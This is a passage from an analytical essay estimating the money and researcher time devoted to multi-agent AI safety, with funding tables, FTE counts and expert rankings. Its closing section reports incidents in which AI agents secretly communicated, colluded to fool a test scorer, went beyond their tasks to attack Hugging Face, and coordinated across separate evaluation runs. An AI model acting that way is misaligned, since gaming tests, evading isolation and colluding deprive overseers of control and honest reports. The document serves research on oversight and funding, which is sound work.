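How much of this counts as safety research is a matter of judgement, because the programme aims both to enable agents to negotiate and trade and to make this secure. Judging by titles alone, a strict coder would probably count two of the nine teams, one building a tool that reasons about the security of multi-agent protocols and the other working on certifying how groups of robots behave. Two others fit poorly, as one supplies manufacturing data and the other trains single models to produce checkable proofs of their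 own answers. The programme has also moved away from studying strategic behaviour. According to the update log in ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis*, the agency removed "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar and added "Foundations of Generative Security".

A strict coder might therefore count a fifth of the budget, or $3.2 million a year, while a generous one might count all $15.8 million. Few other judgements affect the total as much.

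Safeguarded AI is easier to leave out, although a keyword search would find it. In its *Funded projects* list for the programme, ARIA describes using "fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems". These agents are tools for checking other systems, and the work isn't about harm from their interactions. Including the programme's £59 million would more than double the British figure.

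### General safety funds

Most safety money comes from funds with no separate budget for interaction, so counting it means finding the relevant projects inside them. The Alignment Project supports about 60 projects, at an average of about £450,000 ($570,000) each. Business Today reports that the fund's fields include economics and game theory, but a game theory project there may well be about debate between two models, which doesn't pass the safety rule. Assuming average-sized projects that last two years, the Alignment Project contributes $0.3 million a year if one project passes the rule and $1.7 million a year if six do.

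The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, an average of about $450,000 each, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. At least one of the projects, the Institute for Decentralized AI's work on overseeing networks of agents, is clearly about interactions among AI systems. Some small funding sources are dedicated to this area, such as Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, which favours practical systems over pure theory.

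Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, matters more because of its size. EA Crux Project puts its yearly AI safety grants at $50–80 million, more than those of the next three funders on its list combined. A recent grant shows how hard this money is to classify. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded in September 2026. Critch co-wrote one of the 2020 papers behind the claim that interactions among AI systems are neglected, so some of the institute's dozens of theorists may end up working on them. But the first research term doesn't start until January 2027, so there are no projects to classify yet.

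### Public agencies

Public money is probably the least certain part of the total, because agencies fund broad subjects such as trustworthy AI or autonomous systems, and interaction among agents is often only one part of a larger project. For example, the Defense Department award that Ventsias describes pays about $1.5 million a year for combining machine learning with logical rules. The Maryland group will also study several AI systems that share knowledge over limited bandwidth. This is multi-agent research, but it concerns reliability under tight resources rather than collusion or price spirals, and the announcement doesn't state a budget for it.

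In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* covers 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most, for protecting systems such as financial markets and transport from AI-related risks. A project on trading agents would fit the scheme well, but so would many projects that involve only one AI system.

There is even less evidence for the European Union. EA Crux Project estimates that the EU's Horizon Europe programme provides €50–100 million a year of "relevant funding", meaning relevant to safety in general. It gives similar ranges for a US cybersecurity programme, the US defence research agency DARPA and the UK's engineering research council. The four upper estimates total about $260 million, at $1.10 to the euro. These estimates are no better sourced than the 5%, so they can serve only as trial values. If 1.9% of that money went to multi-agent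 safety, matching its share of safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences, that would be $4.9 million.

### A low and a high total

The table below adds up outside funding for multi-agent safety research in the twelve months after the June call's awards begin. It leaves out what AI companies spend on their own staff, which they don't publish by topic.

| Source | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) | Reason for the difference |
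|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 call | 2.5 | 10.0 | Half awarded over two years, or all in one |
| Scaling Trust | 3.2 | 15.8 | A fifth counts, or all of it |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's own grants | 0.1 | 1.0 | Strict coding, or all grants with an allowance for unpublished ones and fellowships |
| Alignment Project | 0.3 | 1.7 | One project in 60, or six |
| AI Safety Fund | 0.2 | 0.5 | One average grant over two years, or in one |
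| Other philanthropy | 0 | 2.5 | Nothing identified, or 1.9% of $130 million |
| Other public agencies | 0 | 4.9 | Nothing identified, or 1.9% of $260 million |
| ARIA's part of the call, if already in Scaling Trust | −0.5 | 0 | An equal fifth of the call, or no overlap |
| Total | 5.8 | 36.4 | |

The $130 million is the high end of the range EA Crux Project gives for four philanthropic funders combined. The 1.9% in the last two positive rows comes from a count of papers, so those rows can't be used to check whether the share of money matches the share of papers.

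Even a sixfold range rules out some totals. Funding of around $100 million a year would require a large programme that nobody has announced, or a definition much looser than the safety rule. Almost no funding is no longer plausible either, unless the partners in the June call award very little and ARIA cuts back.

Most of the money is also new. The June call and Scaling Trust, which opened its main research calls in 2026, make up about 90% of the low total after allowing for overlap. Without them, the low total is $0.6 million. In February 2025, when Hammond and colleagues called multi-agent risks understudied, identifiable grants were therefore a small fraction of those planned for 2027.

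Even the high total is small compared with ordinary research budgets. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* reports that two British labs for fundamental AI research will share £60 million over six years. That is $12.6 million a year, twice the low total and about a third of the high one.

### Dividing by a whole

None of the three comparisons has a fully satisfactory denominator. For philanthropy, the four funders in the wiki article together give $75–130 million a year. That list omits Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, so their multi-agent grants must be added to the denominator as well as the numerator. For all safety spending, the only available figures are the article's sector estimates for 2024, which are probably too low for 2026. For AI research and development, companies seldom report AI separately from their other research, so the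 table uses an illustrative round figure of $100 billion.

| Whole | Size per year | Low share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic safety funding | $87–132 million | 1.7% | 15% |
| All safety spending | $700 million–1.22 billion | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| AI research and development | $100 billion (illustrative) | 0.006% | 0.036% |

The first row counts company grants as philanthropy and leaves out public money and the Alignment Project, which has both public and private backers. Its high share depends heavily on all the money from the June call being spent within a year. If the projects ran for two years, the share would fall to about 10%, and it would be lower still if philanthropic safety funding has grown since the article's figures.

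The second row has the opposite mismatch. The total includes companies' spending, but the amount for interaction doesn't, because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. If they devote 1.9% of their safety budgets to interaction, both ends of the range rise by about 1.1 percentage points, to 1.6% and 6.3%. The circulating 5% falls inside that range, but this hardly confirms it, because the range uses the same article's totals. Most of the range also lies below 5%.

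Readers can substitute their own total in the third row. The shares double at $50 billion and halve at $200 billion, but they stay below 0.1 percent in every case.

Data-centre investment is a poor substitute, although companies publish it, because data centres last for years and mostly serve customers. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on one, writes the cost off over five years and uses a fifth of the capacity for research. The research cost is then $400 million a year, or 4% of the investment. Using the full $10 billion would make each field's share of AI research spending look 25 times smaller than it is. It could also count the same computing twice, because a research team's budget often already includes a charge for the machines it uses.

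The computing that researchers use belongs in the total, but grant figures often leave it out. The two British labs, for instance, get computing time worth tens of millions of pounds on top of their £60 million. If multi-agent experiments need more computing than other safety research, as simulations with many copies of a large model might, counting only cash grants understates the area's share. A count should therefore include the value of donated computing in both the area's funding and the total, or leave it out of both.

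## Counting the researchers

A count of people can include company researchers who never publish, but nobody keeps a register of how AI researchers spend their time. Estimates of public research on the safety of interacting AI systems are based on websites, publication lists and guesswork, and fall somewhere between 10 and 25 full-time equivalents (FTE).

### From names to working time

The simplest method is to list the organisations in a field, count the researchers on their staff pages, and remove those who work on something else or have already been counted. Readers' comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a count from 2022, show how much this last step can matter. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, had five people on the relevant page. The count already included one of them at another centre, and another did not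 seem to work on safety, which left three. The estimate for Epoch, a research organisation, fell from ten to four. Errors of this size are negligible in a total of 300 but would distort a total of 20.

Staff pages also don't show how people divide their time. A fellow on a three-month programme contributes only 0.25 FTE over the year, but appears on a website like any other researcher.

Author lists help estimate how much time researchers spend on multi-agent safety. If two of a researcher's ten papers in a year are on the subject, that researcher can count as 0.2 full-time equivalents (FTE). The method works badly for professors, whose names often appear on papers their students did most of the work on, and for students who spend a whole year on a thesis and publish nothing.

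Researchers know best how they spend their own time, but a survey can overstate the share working on a subject because people who care about the subject are more likely to respond. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 safety researchers work on multi-agent safety, and that 60% of them answer a survey about it, compared with 20% of the other 980. The respondents would be 12 specialists and 196 others, giving an estimate of 5.8% when the true share is 2%.

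Most published figures are informed guesses. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives "an intuitive guess" for each organisation, based on its team page, LinkedIn profiles and output. Such guesses can be quite good for an organisation with five staff and a clear purpose, but they are much weaker for a company with thousands of employees, where both the number of people working on safety and the share of their time it takes have to be guessed.

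### The 2025 review of safety agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) has separate estimates for research on groups of AI systems. It divides technical safety research from December 2024 to November 2025 into 74 agendas (lines of work with similar methods or aims) and estimates the number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers for 63 of them. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they expected to be "off by some additional unknown factor". Many of the estimates are little more than orders of magnitude, such as 10–100 FTE for monitoring models' written reasoning.

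The review relied partly on language models to collect and sort its links, and the people who checked the results missed some errors. A reader connected with AE Studio, a company in the review, pointed out that three of the titles listed for its work did not exist, although the links led to real papers. Each entry received little time, though errors in titles don't necessarily affect the FTE figures.

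Two entries are about multiple AI systems. One, estimated at 10 FTE, covers theory, mainly the use of game theory to predict how groups of agents will behave. The other, estimated at 10–15 FTE, covers tools for designing, testing and auditing systems with several agents. Both belong to a group of six entries called "multi-agent first", which totals 40–65 FTE.

The 20–25 FTE of the two narrower entries are a better starting point than the larger figure, which mostly covers work on other topics. Three of the other four entries are about aligning AI with many people's values, with human practices and institutions, or with a social contract. A single AI system that serves a whole city fairly could fit any of them. The fourth, "Aligning what?", covers AI economies as well as human institutions and the competing drives within a single AI, so some of its 5–10 FTE probably belong in the count.

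The table adds up the ranges for every agenda that has one. Three entries have an estimate of "100+", which the table counts as 100 at both ends of the range, so the high total is too low by an unknown amount.

| Group of agendas | Low (FTE) | High (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling and understanding models from their behaviour | 311 | 915 |
| Studying models' internal workings | 384 | 934 |
| Evaluations | 361 | 690 |
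| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 12 | 115 |
| Using AI to make AI safe | 20 | 80 |
| Theory | 14 | 73 |
| "Multi-agent first" | 40 | 65 |
| Total | 1,142 | 2,872 |

Using the midpoint of every range, the two entries' share is 1.1%. Their low estimate and the high estimates for all other entries give the lowest possible share, 20 / (20 + 2,847), or 0.7%. The reverse gives the highest, 25 / (25 + 1,122), or 2.2%. Either extreme is unlikely, because the reviewers would have to have erred in one direction for one subject and in the other for nearly all the rest.

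Eleven agendas have no estimate of their own. More than half of them fall under what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, nudging a model towards better behaviour, mostly in the later stages of training. The review gives a single figure for this whole area, more than 500 FTE "in some sense", because the post-training teams at most AI companies do this work. It is debatable whether the work is safety research, since it makes models more useful to paying customers as well as safer, and including 500 FTE for it lowers every share.

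| What counts as multi-agent | Share without post-training teams | Share with 500 FTE of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and tools for multiple AIs (20–25 FTE) | 0.7–2.2% | 0.6–1.5% |
| All six "multi-agent first" entries (40–65 FTE) | 1.4–5.6% | 1.2–3.9% |

The other five agendas without an estimate, which include debate and agent foundations, would lower the shares a little further.

### The same people under two headings

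The review lists nine people under tools for multiple AIs. Seven of them also appear under theory, so the two entries largely describe the same community. The seven include Andrew Critch and Lewis Hammond, whose papers are the source of much of the claim that this work is neglected.

That may make 20–25 FTE too high, but the review does not explain how the reviewers arrived at their estimates. A person who splits the week evenly between theory and tools should count as 0.5 FTE under each, which makes the sum correct. If the reviewers counted each of the seven as a full person both times, the sum is seven too high and the real figure is 13–18 FTE. The theory entry names 13 people and four organisations but gives an estimate of only 10 FTE, so the reviewers must have assumed that many of them work on it part time. They may have been less careful with the tools entry, where the estimate exceeds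 the number of names.

Double counting also inflates the denominator. Arb Research warns that people and papers can appear under several agendas, and interpretability researchers could easily fit three or four. The share stays the same if double counting is as common in other areas as in research on AI interactions, but if it is more common in other areas, the true share is higher than the table suggests.

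As a rough check, the two entries account for 24 of the 772 papers and posts listed under all the agendas, or 3.1%, which is nearly three times their share of FTE at the midpoints. Researchers in this area may publish more per person, since a game-theory paper doesn't need a large team or many computers. The reviewers may also have underestimated how many people work in the area. The list can't show which explanation is right, because it was assembled from forum posts and a few search terms.

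The outputs also don't match the safety rule exactly. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, which is under tools, appears from its title to be a training method that uses a game, much like the programs that learn by playing against themselves. Meanwhile, Thao Pham's study of scheming between language models is under evaluations for scheming, and a benchmark of collaboration and deception among several agents is under red-teaming. The first kind of misplacement raises the estimate and the second lowers it. The second could have the larger effect, because red-teaming alone has 57 outputs and more than 100 FTE. If a tenth of that work concerned harm from interaction, it would add at least 10 FTE.

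### How large is the safety field?

The review's total of at least 1,142 FTE is nearly double the 604 FTE that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts in technical safety research at 67 active organisations. The analysis also counts about 500 FTE in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, for a total of about 1,100. Some of the difference between 1,142 and 604 must come from people the review counted more than once, and some from academic groups missing from the analysis's list of organisations.

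The list gives each organisation one category. Two are under "multi-agent alignment": Vincent Conitzer's research group, with 8 FTE, and Softmax, founded in 2025, with 3 FTE. Their 11 FTE are 1.8% of the 604, close to the review's share. The two shares could easily have differed, because 11 FTE is a small total that depends on a few labels. Moving ACS, which the review associates with theory for multiple AIs, from "interdisciplinary" to this category would raise the figure to 16 FTE, or 2.6%. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which won a grant to study how agents acquire goals such as spite, is on the non-technical list. The Cooperative AI Foundation is on neither list.

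The historical figures can't be used to measure growth in multi-agent alignment. The analysis gives each organisation its 2025 size for every year since it was founded, so the area has no researchers before 2022, when the list dates Conitzer's group. This method also overstates the size of the whole field in its early years and understates its growth. The analysis counts about 50 people working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2015. A reader who knew the field then thought there were at most 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

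The current figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, as the author found groups that already existed then. This reader suggested that the true total might be 50–100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTE. In a separate exchange about the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the author acknowledged never having come across some organisations that a reader had listed.

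The figures for companies are the least certain. The analysis lists 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a total of 85. A March 2026 newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gave a much higher figure. The companies had declined to supply numbers, so Olson turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and xAI. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000. This share fits the rough limits in Arb Research's review, which puts the safety teams of five large companies at between less than 1% and less than 5% of staff.

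Glass.ai used a broad definition that included people working on security or on preventing harm to users' mental health, people on temporary fellowships, and participants in schemes that pay outsiders for finding bugs. Some of the 373 therefore do little research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic nevertheless called the figures too low. Anthropic objected that safety is part of all its main teams, so its total of 119 left out many people whose daily work is reducing risks from advanced AI.

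Replacing the 85 with the 373 raises the field's total to 892 technical FTE. The table shows how the share depends on which numbers are used together.

| Multi-agent FTE | Out of 604 | Out of 892 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (organisations with the multi-agent label) | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 13 (the review's low estimate, less seven possible duplicates) | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 25 (the review's high estimate) | 4.1% | 2.8% |

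The last two rows divide a count from one source by a total from another, so the total may leave out some of the people counted. The column for 892 also adds company staff to the total without adding any company staff who work on interaction to the count. Even so, no reasonable pairing of these figures puts interaction's share of publicly visible technical safety research much above 4%. Both sources leave most legal and organisational research out of the technical total, although some of it would pass the safety rule.

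All these people were working in the area before the June 2026 funding call. Outside funding for the year after the call's awards, estimated earlier at $5.8 million to $36.4 million, would pay for 23 to 146 FTE at an illustrative $250,000 each. Even 23 FTE is about as large as the review's estimate for the whole area. Either the number of people will grow quickly, or a good part of the money will go to researchers who already do this work under another name.

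### University researchers on multi-agent systems

Lists of safety organisations omit most of the academics who have studied interacting agents for decades. Their main meeting is the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). Its proceedings would be a good sampling frame, since one can count each author once, look up their other papers and estimate how much of the year they spend on interacting agents. Attendance figures would be worse, because they include visitors from other fields and leave out co-authors who did not attend.

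If 2,000 of these academics spend half their time on multi-agent research, they add 1,000 FTE to the total for the field as a whole. That is at least 40 times the review's figure for theory and tools, so specialists from the safety field would hardly affect the total.

For multi-agent safety research, the result depends on how much of those 1,000 FTE goes into finding or preventing harm. The next table uses the same invented number and adds only the safety part of the academics' time to both the numerator and the review's total for safety research.

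| Part of academics' multi-agent work that is about safety | FTE added | Multi-agent safety FTE | Share of safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20–25 | 0.7–2.2% |
| 1% | 10 | 30–35 | 1.0–3.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 70–75 | 2.4–6.3% |
| 10% | 100 | 120–125 | 4.0–10.0% |

A large group with a slight interest in safety can do more safety work in total than a small group working on it full time. This is probably the easiest way for the existing counts of people to be badly wrong. Two coders could check this without much effort by applying the safety rule to a few hundred randomly chosen AAMAS papers.

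The bottom rows still overstate the share, because lists of safety organisations omit academics who work on robustness, formal verification and computer security, and a fair count would include them.

### Work that companies do not publish

If 1.9% of the 373 company staff worked on interaction, matching its share of the conference papers on safety, that would be seven people. At 5% it would be 19, and at 10% it would be 37, more than the number of people in the review's two entries combined. Private work at companies could therefore double the total, and there is little evidence about it.

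Team names are the easiest clue to find. Arb Research lists 13 teams at Anthropic that work on safety and related questions, including one for control, one for the character of its models and one for their welfare. It lists seven teams or working groups at Google DeepMind. None of them has a name that refers to interaction among agents. But Delaney and colleagues pointed out that Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research in 2024, and that team isn't on the list. A list of safety teams will miss research on interaction that a company files under another heading. Arb Research's review also names Google DeepMind as a funder of both its entries on multiple AIs.

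At some companies, safety work is also hard to separate from other work. According to the review, Meta describes its safety work as "integrated into" research on capabilities. When a company spreads work across its staff like this, counting full-time specialists can miss most of it. For example, a thousand engineers who each spend 2% of their time on how agents affect one another add up to 20 full-time equivalents, but none of them would describe this as their job.

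Job advertisements are dated, and they often describe a post in more detail than a team page does. An advertisement for a researcher to study collusion between agents would be good evidence that a company wanted such work done, but it would not show how many people the company hired, if any. An advertisement that mentions only "multi-agent systems" would show even less, because the job could be to make a company's teams of coding agents faster. Anyone counting researchers this way would have to apply the safety rule to the duties described and ignore the job title.

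System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are more direct evidence of the work. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's run to 60 pages and now contain much of its public safety research, which a count of papers misses. If a 2026 card describes a test in which several copies of a model could collude, or one agent could pass malicious instructions to another, somebody at the company or working for it designed and ran that test.

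The card doesn't show how many hours went into a test. One engineer might add a second agent to an existing test in a week, while a team might spend a year building a simulated market, and either could end up as a page in the card. Many tests with several agents also measure only how well the agents finish a task. The absence of a test from the card is weak evidence that none was run, because a company may withhold results that would help attackers. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have weak incentives to study harm involving other firms' agents, which is a reason to expect little such work but not a measurement of how much is done.

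A company could settle most of this by publishing how many full-time-equivalent staff it assigns to harm from interactions among AI systems, and how it defines that work. This would not reveal its methods or results. Until companies do so, a fair count of researchers needs to include a separate allowance for company staff, and anywhere from a handful to several dozen is defensible.

### Agents that do research

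Human working time no longer accounts for all the labour that goes into research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. There is no accepted way to convert a count of agents into FTE.

If the 30,000 agents ran all day, every day, they would work about 263 million hours a year. A full-time person works about 1,800 hours, so if an agent's hour counted the same as a person's, the agents would supply 146,000 FTE, or 13 times the combined staff of the four companies that Glass.ai examined. But an agent's hour may produce nothing useful, or may repeat what another agent has just done. The total falls to 1,460 FTE if it takes 100 agent-hours to replace one hour of a skilled person's work, and to 146 FTE if it takes 1,000. The figure of 30,000 is also a count at one point in time, which doesn't establish that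 so many agents run around the clock.

One could estimate the exchange rate between agent-hours and human hours from a sample of finished tasks. For each result that researchers used, someone would judge how long a skilled person would have needed, subtract the time people spent giving instructions and checking, and divide by the agent-hours, including failed attempts. This would still overstate the effort in some cases, because agents are cheap enough to use for work that no laboratory would have hired people to do, such as reading a million lines of experimental logs.

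The share of effort then becomes

share = (human FTE on the area + AI labour on the area) / (all human FTE + all AI labour)

with AI labour converted to FTE. Suppose that 22 of 900 human researchers work on multi-agent safety, or 2.4%. If AI labour worth another 900 FTE joins the field and 0.5% of it goes to the area, the share falls to 26.5 / 1,800, or 1.5%. If 5% of it goes to the area, the share rises to 67 / 1,800, or 3.7%. In both cases the same 22 people are doing the same work as before. What matters is which problems their employers give to the agents, and a total number of agents doesn't show that.

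Research on interactions among AI systems may suit automation fairly well, since an agent can set up a simulated market, change one rule and run it again overnight. But adding more of these agents won't do much to get rival companies to test their own agents together sooner.

Measuring effort in computing power avoids the need for an exchange rate. The usual unit is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour, adjusted for chip speed. Data centres record it automatically, and nobody has to judge how skilled the work was. Computing power is also scarce, which limits the experiments a team can run. Accounts that leave it out can mislead. Arb Research gives Google DeepMind's stated spending for 2024 as £1.3 billion, but notes that this excludes most of the real cost, such as the computing for the Gemini models.

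Measuring effort by computing use, though, gives too little weight to theory and too much to large simulations. A proof about bargaining between agents may take a year and almost no chip-hours, so the theory entry in the review would shrink to almost nothing, and large simulations would make up most of the total. If each of n agents writes a message in every round and reads everyone else's, the group reads n(n − 1) messages per round. Ten agents read 90, and 100 agents read 9,900. The larger experiment involves 110 times as much reading but may need no more thought from the researchers.

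Multi-agent research poses a further problem because agents can be both the researchers and the subjects. If one agent sets up a simulated market and 100 others trade in it for an hour, the platform may record 101 agent-hours, but only one of them was research labour. To count its AI labour, a company would have to log researcher hours and subject hours separately. It would also have to choose between agent-hours and chip-hours, since the agents run on the chips and adding the two would count the same work twice.

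## What "neglected" means and whether the argument holds

Most of the available counts put multi-agent safety at a few percent of AI safety research or less. That alone doesn't make the area neglected, because a small problem deserves only a little effort. People who call an area neglected may mean that it gets a small share of some total, a small amount of money or time, or less than experts recommend. They may also mean that the next dollar would do more good there than elsewhere. If they are right, a funder could reduce total harm by moving money into the area until the next dollar would do equal good everywhere.

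These standards can disagree. In the invented example below, a field spends $200 million a year.

| Standard | Interaction among agents | Robustness of single models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the field's money | 2% | 40% |
| Amount per year | $4 million | $80 million |
| Share that experts recommend | 5% | 30% |
| Harm that the next $1 million would prevent | $2 million | $6 million |

The next $1 million could prevent three times as much harm if it went to robustness rather than interaction, even though interaction looks neglected by share, amount and expert advice, and robustness already gets more than the experts recommend. This could happen if only a few groups could run good experiments on interaction and all of them already had enough money. A small share can also be a large amount, since 2% of a $5 billion field is $100 million.

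Only the next-dollar standard leads directly to the advice to spend more.

### What experts have recommended

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote one of the 2020 papers behind the neglect claim, rated ten research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He gave each area a score out of 10 for how neglected it was in 2015 and in 2020, and forecast its score for 2030. He also scored how much each area helps to prevent harm on the scale of human extinction. He called all the scores "entirely subjective". Five of the ten areas appear below.

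| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (agents that learn together by trial and error) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

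The zero in the first row is Critch's rating for multi-agent research in the broad sense, so it doesn't retract the neglect claim. He gave this research only 2 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mostly to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might endanger people. Accountability was the only one of the ten areas that he placed in settings with several people and several AI systems, and he expected it to stay fairly neglected. None of the ten is multi-agent safety research. The scores have no unit, so nobody can work out how many researchers it would take to bring a score from 4 to 0.

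The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which also produced the count of 80 company papers, surveyed a larger group. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area they knew, respondents rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get each area's "promise" score.

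| Area | Rank | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |

Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as the top 30 of 105 areas, but 29 had too few ratings to rank, so it was the top 30 of 76.

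The ranks depend on very few raters. If one more person had rated the tractability of multi-agent security at 2, its average would have dropped to 3.71 and its rank from eighth to fifteenth or lower. Most of those invited had written papers in the areas they were asked about, so the people who rated multi-agent research may well have worked on it themselves. This bias affects every area, so comparisons between areas are a little more reliable than the scores themselves.

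O'Brien and colleagues asked about an extra $10 million, which comes closer to the next-dollar standard than any count of papers can. But their ratings measure agreement rather than the amount of benefit, so someone who strongly agrees that an area matters gives it a 5 whether they expect it to save 200 lives or two million. O'Brien and colleagues also call work such as multi-agent testbeds "undercapitalized relative to risk", although they didn't measure what anyone was spending on it. IAPS later proposed four research goals for the US government's 2025 research plan, one of which was to evaluate, secure and support multi-agent systems.

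A broader group gave the subject less prominence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and a meeting in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann call three priorities critical after the past year's developments: misuse, models that anyone can download and alter, and AI systems that resist oversight. Testing groups of agents under attack appears further down, as one of six priorities for AI agents in the economy. In a companion report on managing the risks of agents, "multi-agent stability" is one of ten principles, and Casper and Mindermann say that practice on multi-agent systems is less settled than for some of the other principles.

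The document is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the 2025 editions of both describe research directions without ranking them. A funder's agenda can be just as hard to turn into a budget. Schmidt Sciences, for example, groups multi-agent risks with the oversight of superhuman systems under one of three aims.

None of these experts named a sum or a share for multi-agent safety. They agree that the area deserves attention, and some say it deserves more than it gets. But without a recommended figure, nobody can calculate the difference between current spending and what these experts think it should be.

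### The argument for spending more

People who want more money for the area usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Little effort goes to multi-agent safety.
2. The harm from interacting AI systems could be large.
3. Other work will not remove that harm.
4. More effort would reduce it.
5. Therefore, funders should spend more on multi-agent safety.

The four premises correspond to four factors in an estimate of what the next $1 million would achieve:

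harm prevented = harm at stake × fraction that other work leaves × fraction of the remainder removed by each 1% rise in effort × percentage rise in effort that $1 million buys

Suppose $10 billion of harm is at stake and other work would leave 20% of it, or $2 billion. Suppose also that current effort is $20 million and that each 1% increase in effort prevents 0.01% of the remaining harm. Another $1 million would increase effort by 5% and prevent $2 billion × 0.0001 × 5 = $1 million of harm. It would prevent only $100,000 if other work left 2% of the harm instead of 20%, or if current effort were $200 million instead of $20 million.

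Counts of papers, money and people help estimate only the last factor. An equally large error in any other factor would matter as much, and the other factors are much harder to measure. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the four premises alone. If $1 million spent on interpretability would prevent $3 million of harm, a funder should spend it there, even if all four premises are true.

### Does the area get little effort?

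The best objection is that the counts are out of date. Outside funding for the year after the June 2026 call's awards may total between $5.8 million and $36.4 million, most of it new. Another $1 million would add 17% to the low figure but less than 3% to the high one. A funder who relies on a 2025 description of the area could therefore overestimate the value of the next grant several times over.

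But even the high figure is small, and funding can grow faster than researchers can be trained, so the premise holds for now. It may be the first of the four premises to fail, because it is the one funders can make false by acting on it.

### Could the harm be large?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

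Whether this was a failure of interaction is debatable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four kinds of misbehaviour. A single agent is enough for two of them, cheating to raise its score and keeping going when a task looks impossible. The other two, unauthorised communication and taking on other agents' goals, require at least two agents.

There is a good case for blaming the individual agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among them. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator's personal account published by Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to finish their tasks and that communicating was a useful way to do it. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation concedes part of this in *Lessons from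 Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), writing that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline on a shared board, and the first agent continued. Other agents read the same board and refused to join in.

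Without the interaction, the harm would probably have shrunk enough to meet the safety rule used for counting papers, though individual agents found some of the security holes and might have done some damage on their own. The evidence is also limited because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

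Anderson discusses two other incidents in which agents worked together.

| Incident | How the agents interacted | Who ran them |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | They shared discoveries and took on one another's goals | OpenAI |
| Tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5, reported in August 2026 | They coordinated across separate test runs and used accounts that other agents had created | Evaluators |
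| Espionage by a group known as GTG-1002, disclosed in November 2025 | One agent split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts for others | The hacking group |

In each case, one organisation ran all the agents that worked together. The incidents therefore support the case for multi-agent safety research but provide little evidence about agents that act for different principals. The German petrol prices remain better evidence about those agents, although the software was much simpler.

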